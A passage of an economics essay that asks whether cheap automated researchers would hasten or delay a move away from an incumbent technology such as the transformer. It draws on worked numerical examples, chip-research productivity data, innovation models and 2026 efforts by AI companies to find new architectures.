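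Forethought lowers r further to account for experts who think the current chip paradigm is near its limits, but still puts it comfortably above 1. It estimates about a 65% chance that the chip technology loop would make AI progress accelerate on its own. The estimate for chip production is about 80%, because twice as many robots could build twice as many robots, and any improvement in robots would push r above 1. For all three loops together, it is about 90%. All the estimates leave out human bottlenecks such as regulation.

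A loop with an r of 4 can still be slow if each cycle requires a new machine, a new resist and several rounds of wafers. Ord's argument about generation time therefore applies more strongly here than to software.

Step 1 multiplies r by 0.6, which also relies on the strong assumption that the elasticity of substitution between labor and the other inputs is 1. At that elasticity, a thousand times the labor raises research input about 63-fold, but at an elasticity of 0.5 the increase is only 2.5-fold. Forethought describes chip technology as virtual, meaning that it consists of design work, but much of the work on the EUV source involved running a machine until something broke.

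The chip production loop partly addresses this, because robots could supply the physical labor as well, but it also has the most prerequisites. Someone first has to develop robots that can build and run a chip factory, and those robots are a new technology that needs its own complements, testing and build-up. Forethought's 80% is a judgment about whether such a loop would accelerate once it was running, not about when it would start.

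## Dividing the labor between the old technology and its rivals

A company with abundant researchers can use them to improve the incumbent technology as well as to look for a successor. It usually has good reason to improve the incumbent, because customers already pay for it and engineers know how to make it better. This work has two opposite effects on a transition. It raises the level a successor must reach before anyone will switch, but it also uses up the incumbent's remaining gains sooner, and a company whose product has stopped improving has more reason to look elsewhere.

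### An example with two curves

All the numbers in this example are invented. The incumbent starts with a performance score of 36 and can never go above 100. Its ordinary research team closes half the remaining gap every four years, so the score is 68 after four years and 84 after eight. Twice as many researchers halve the gap in two years, and four times as many do it in one. With t for the number of years and h for the time needed to halve the gap:

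incumbent's score = 100 − 64 × 2^(−t/h)

The successor starts at 20 points and gains 10 each year that someone works on it. Testing sets that pace, so extra researchers would not speed it up. The successor's own limit is too far off to matter.

The result depends on when work on the successor begins. The third column of the table assumes that a rival company begins in year 0. The last column assumes that nobody begins until the incumbent is within 8 points of its limit, when further work on the incumbent brings little improvement.

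| Researchers on the incumbent | Incumbent within 8 points of its limit | Successor overtakes, if work on it begins in year 0 | Successor overtakes, if work on it waits for the incumbent to flatten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary team | Year 12 | Year 5.6 | Year 19.8 |
| Twice as many | Year 6 | Year 7.5 | Year 13.9 |
| Four times as many | Year 3 | Year 8.0 | Year 11.0 |

Quadrupling the researchers on the incumbent technology delays the transition by 2.4 years if a rival is already being developed, but brings it forward by almost nine years if everyone waits for the incumbent's progress to flatten before working on a rival.

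With four times the researchers, the incumbent flattens in year 3 and the successor overtakes it in year 11. With the ordinary team, a successor started in year 4 would overtake the incumbent at almost the same time. The extra researchers therefore delay the transition if someone would have started the successor before about year 4 without them, and hasten it if nobody would have.

The delay is small because the incumbent can't pass 100. In practice, engineers sometimes raise the limit, as the mask makers did when they extended I-line lithography. If the extra researchers raised it to 150, a successor begun in year 0 would take 13 years to overtake the incumbent. A successor that waited would overtake after 16.8 years, still sooner than with the ordinary team. The limit would have to rise to about 177 before the extra researchers delayed the waiting successor too.

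Genewein and colleagues expect paradigm shifts in AI to come mostly after the current paradigm hits a ceiling, which corresponds to the last column. They think progress might continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the 2020s, but that the current paradigm might equally reach its natural limits by then. If they are right about what triggers a shift, automated researchers who only refined today's models could still bring the next paradigm closer.

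### Eighteen times as many researchers

Chips are the best-known case of growing labor on a maturing technology. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) uses research spending to estimate an eighteenfold increase in the number of researchers behind Moore's law. According to an earlier working paper version, the estimate adds up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers and divides it by the wage of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Research productivity is the growth rate of transistor counts, a steady 35% a year, divided by that number. It fell by 6.8% a year between 1971 and 2014, halving about every ten years.

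The size of the fall depends on what counts as chip research. The fall is eightfold if each company's spending is weighted by the share of its patents that are in semiconductors, and 352-fold if only Intel and AMD are counted. Bloom and colleagues also set λ, the standard growth model's measure of crowding, to 1, which assumes no crowding. At λ = 0.5, the eighteenfold increase in labor would amount to about a fourfold increase in effective effort.

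Transistor counts doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, so each doubling took roughly 14% more effort than the one before, a small increase for anyone with abundant labor. If the industry had had a thousand times as many researchers as it did in 2014, and nothing else had limited it, the same trend would have produced about 48 doublings in ten years, compared with about four for the 2014 workforce. Transistors shrunk that far would be much smaller than an atom. The historical trend measures how quickly research gets harder, but it doesn't account for the physical limit on chip research.

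More labor therefore keeps improving a technology on a flattening curve, though each gain takes more work, until physical limits or the time needed for tests stop further progress. A company with very cheap researchers could go on refining an old technology long after a company with human staff would have given up. It would reach the end of the curve sooner, but it would also make gains that its competitors would have left. How good a successor must be and when the switch happens both depend on the size of those last gains.

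Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to calling this harder research. Chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so the latest doubling added far more density than the first. An earlier draft by Bloom and colleagues put the increase in researchers at 25-fold, so each researcher had become more than a million times as productive, measured by density added. The choice of measure also affects how a young successor looks. A technology that doubles from a tiny base has grown quickly in percentage terms but added little performance, so a manager who judges projects by the performance they add would keep funding the incumbent.

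Bloom and colleagues looked at figures for the whole US economy, which include every new field, and found no sign that easy discoveries in new paradigms have made up for the hard ones in old fields. Research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen 41-fold. This is a rough check, because economic growth depends on much besides invention. The chip figures also include the effort of changing methods, since the industry went through several generations of lithography in those years.

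### Refining old discoveries or seeking new ones

*Long Waves and Short Waves* (Jovanovic and Rob, 1990) models inventors who weigh the prospect of a major new discovery against the chance of successfully refining an old one. Their choice depends on one parameter that describes their beliefs about what they might find and another that gives the cost of making a new discovery relative to the cost of refining an old one.

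This model has infinitely many directions of research. A result in one provides no information about the others, so a disappointment in one does not discourage inventors from trying another. Within a direction, similar techniques have similar value. Inventors consider only the immediate payoff, and they can spend resources to learn what a technique is worth before deciding whether to use it. Research therefore alternates between major discoveries and periods of refinement.

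Automated researchers would shift the balance in this model only by changing inventors' beliefs or the cost of refinement relative to discovery. If they made both cheaper in the same proportion, the relative cost would not change.

Garfagnini and Strulovici (2015), in *Social Experimentation with Interdependent and Expanding Technologies*, doubt that directions are independent, since even radical breakthroughs build on existing technology. Their model places all technologies on a single line, where testing one reveals something about its neighbors. Larger jumps beyond the furthest point tried so far cost more. Each decision-maker lives for two periods and inherits everything earlier ones learned.

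Both effects from the example with two curves appear in their results. A good existing technology makes the next jump less valuable and smaller, because the jump is less likely to beat what people already have. Refinement uses up what is left to learn between known points, which makes a jump attractive again. This alternation eventually ends when a jump turns out so badly that nobody wants to build on it. From then on, people only refine until they settle on one standard.

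This stagnation happens partly because nobody in the model counts the benefit to those who come later. An earlier version, *Social Learning and Innovation Cycles* (Garfagnini and Strulovici, 2012), notes that a generation that did count it could end the stagnation. Automated researchers could help if they made several more jumps affordable after a failure, but the company paying for them would also need to expect to profit from what those jumps led to.

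The model closest to the case of abundant researchers is in *Search Speed and Theory Discovery* (Camuffo, Gambardella and Pignataro, 2024). A single firm divides its time between looking for a new paradigm and drawing ideas from its current one, which holds a fixed number of them. If it searches faster, it finds more ideas early and fewer later. The firm starts looking for a new paradigm once the old one's yield declines, and it starts sooner if it has more research capacity. Moving on early benefits a firm that searches quickly, but when search is slow, a firm that is very good at finding new paradigms does worse because it moves on while good ideas remain in the old one.

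That supports the idea that abundant labor brings the switch forward, but the model by Camuffo and colleagues leaves out the opposite effect. In the model, a new paradigm adds its ideas to the firm's stock no matter how good the old technology has become, so it doesn't have to outperform that technology first. The model also leaves out competitors.

The evidence comes from almost 39,000 company-years of data on US public companies with patents between 1980 and 2021. Companies patented across a wider range of technologies in the years when their search sped up. However, the measure of speed compares a company's patents in one year with its patents the next year in fields where it was already active, so a company that only cut back on its old fields would appear to have sped up. Both speed and breadth fell until about 2000 and rose afterwards, so anything else with the same timing, such as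 a change in how companies use patents, could have produced the link between them.

### Rivals that choose the same projects

A company's choice also depends on what its competitors are doing. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) ask whether competing researchers choose projects that are too similar. In their model, two firms each pick one project from a line of possible projects. Projects close together on the line tend to succeed or fail together, and unusual projects, far from the middle, cost more. The firm with the better result takes the whole prize, and society benefits only from that result.

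The two firms end up closer together than would be best for society. When a firm moves away from its rival, the rival becomes more likely to succeed if that firm fails. Society gains from this, but the firm earns nothing for it.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how strong this pull can be. One firm pursues a popular approach with a 50% chance of working. A second firm can join it, so that both succeed and split a $100 million prize or both fail. Or it can take a separate approach with an independent 30% chance of working. Joining is worth $25 million on average. The separate approach is worth $22.5 million, because the second firm has a 15% chance of winning the whole prize and a 15% chance of sharing it. The second firm therefore joins, and the chance that anyone succeeds is 50% instead of 65%.

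Dasgupta and Maskin call their conclusion tentative. They fix the number of firms at two and assume that the winner collects the full social value of its discovery. In a version where the projects are independent, competition makes firms take too much risk if very good results are likely enough. Competing firms might therefore pursue many similar long shots.

Abundant researchers would weaken this incentive within a company, since an owner of both teams would choose the 65%. It would remain between companies, for the same reason the second firm joined the first.

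### How AI research divides its effort in 2026

The large AI companies rarely say how much of their research goes into refining the transformer and how much into finding a replacement, so outsiders have to judge from indirect evidence. Past progress gives companies a reason to refine. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen about threefold a year over the past decade, and they attribute this mostly to many small improvements. But Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gains between 2012 and 2023 to the move to transformers. A company that concentrates on refinement gives up little if Genewein and colleagues are right, but a great deal if Gundlach and colleagues are.

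In September, Sakana AI, a Japanese company whose chief technology officer, Llion Jones, is one of the inventors of the transformer, announced a group for research outside the current paradigm. The company argues that the paradigm's success keeps researchers from looking elsewhere (Sakana AI, 2026). The standard architecture, optimizer and training objectives work so well that people can keep making progress by adjusting them, so researchers have an incentive to fix problems such as confident falsehoods and high energy use within the paradigm. Switching to something different may also leave them worse off at first. By Sakana AI's account, artificial neural networks existed from the 1970s but began to beat the alternatives across many fields only in the mid-2010s.

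Sakana AI's remedy is to give researchers time, permission to fail, and freedom from pressure to raise benchmark scores. It also wants them to do work nobody else would do, which protects them from being beaten to publication. Its group has produced a way of training networks of up to 1,000 layers without backpropagation, the standard training method. The company markets itself as different, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, and it offers no comparison between free and directed researchers. The argument fits Garfagnini and Strulovici's model, in which past success makes the next jump smaller.

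Some people who built the current systems have left to look for alternatives. Jerry Tworek, formerly a leading advocate of reinforcement learning at OpenAI, founded Core Automation with Rohan Anil, who had co-led pretraining for Google's Gemini models. The Chinese technology outlet Synced (机器之心) reported their views in *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026). Tworek had thought in 2024 that large-scale reinforcement learning might produce human-level AI by 2025. He now thinks that today's models cannot keep learning once people are using them. New information in a prompt lasts only as long as the prompt does, and retraining on new data can destroy old skills. Core Automation wants to build learning into the architecture itself.

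Even this company's founders say that a new architecture does not have to abandon the transformer completely, and Anil thinks an architecture that runs badly on real hardware has no practical value. Chipmakers design their products for the kind of computation that transformers do, so his condition favors successors that resemble the transformer. Sakana AI met the same obstacle with sparse networks, in which only a few units are active at a time. It had to develop new data formats and low-level code with Nvidia before such networks ran efficiently on Nvidia's chips.

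AI tools may also influence which questions scientists choose. *A Quest for AI Knowledge* (Gans 2025) models scientists whose results reach decision-makers through an AI system that fills in the gaps between known facts. If the system is moderately capable, scientists limit the novelty of their work to the range it can handle. They clearly become more ambitious only when it is very capable. The model concerns AI that uses research, not AI that does it, so it shows only one way AI could narrow the search.

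### Whether cheap labor makes long shots affordable

In Jovanovic and Rob's terms, the question is how automated researchers change the relative cost of a new discovery. The answer depends on how that cost divides between labor and testing. The table shows the costs of three hypothetical projects, in thousands of dollars, before and after the price of labor falls a hundredfold.

| Project | Labor | Testing | Total cost | Total with cheap labor | Projects a $4 million budget buys, before and after |
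|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement of the incumbent | 90 | 10 | 100 | 10.9 | 40, then about 370 |
| Long shot with a small test | 390 | 10 | 400 | 13.9 | 10, then about 290 |
| Long shot with a large test | 200 | 200 | 400 | 202 | 10, then about 20 |

Before the change, either long shot costs four times as much as a refinement. Afterwards, the one with a small test costs only 1.3 times as much, so a company should pursue many more of that kind. The one with a large test costs 18.5 times as much. The company can afford twice as many of these as before, but a manager comparing them with refinements would probably move labor toward the old technology.

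Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023) reach a compatible conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, using a model in which AI predicts which hypotheses are most promising. Better predictions can shorten the search and make it more likely to succeed, but a company may not see these gains unless it also invests heavily in testing capacity.

In AI research, ideas that a laboratory can judge on one chip belong in the table's second row, and those whose advantage appears only at scale belong in the third, where experimental compute is scarce. Small-scale alternatives to the transformer would therefore multiply quickly, while the few ideas tried in large training runs would still mostly be refinements of it. Automated researchers also run on chips that could serve customers, so using them costs more in lost sales as the transformer improves.

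But a company that carries out 370 refinements for the price of 40 will use up the incumbent's easy gains much sooner. Each later refinement will then be worth less, which makes the long shot more attractive. In the table, the long shot with a large test becomes as attractive as it was before labor got cheap if the next refinement yields about a fifth of the old gain, or if better small-scale tests cut the cost of the long shot's test to about a fifth of what it was.
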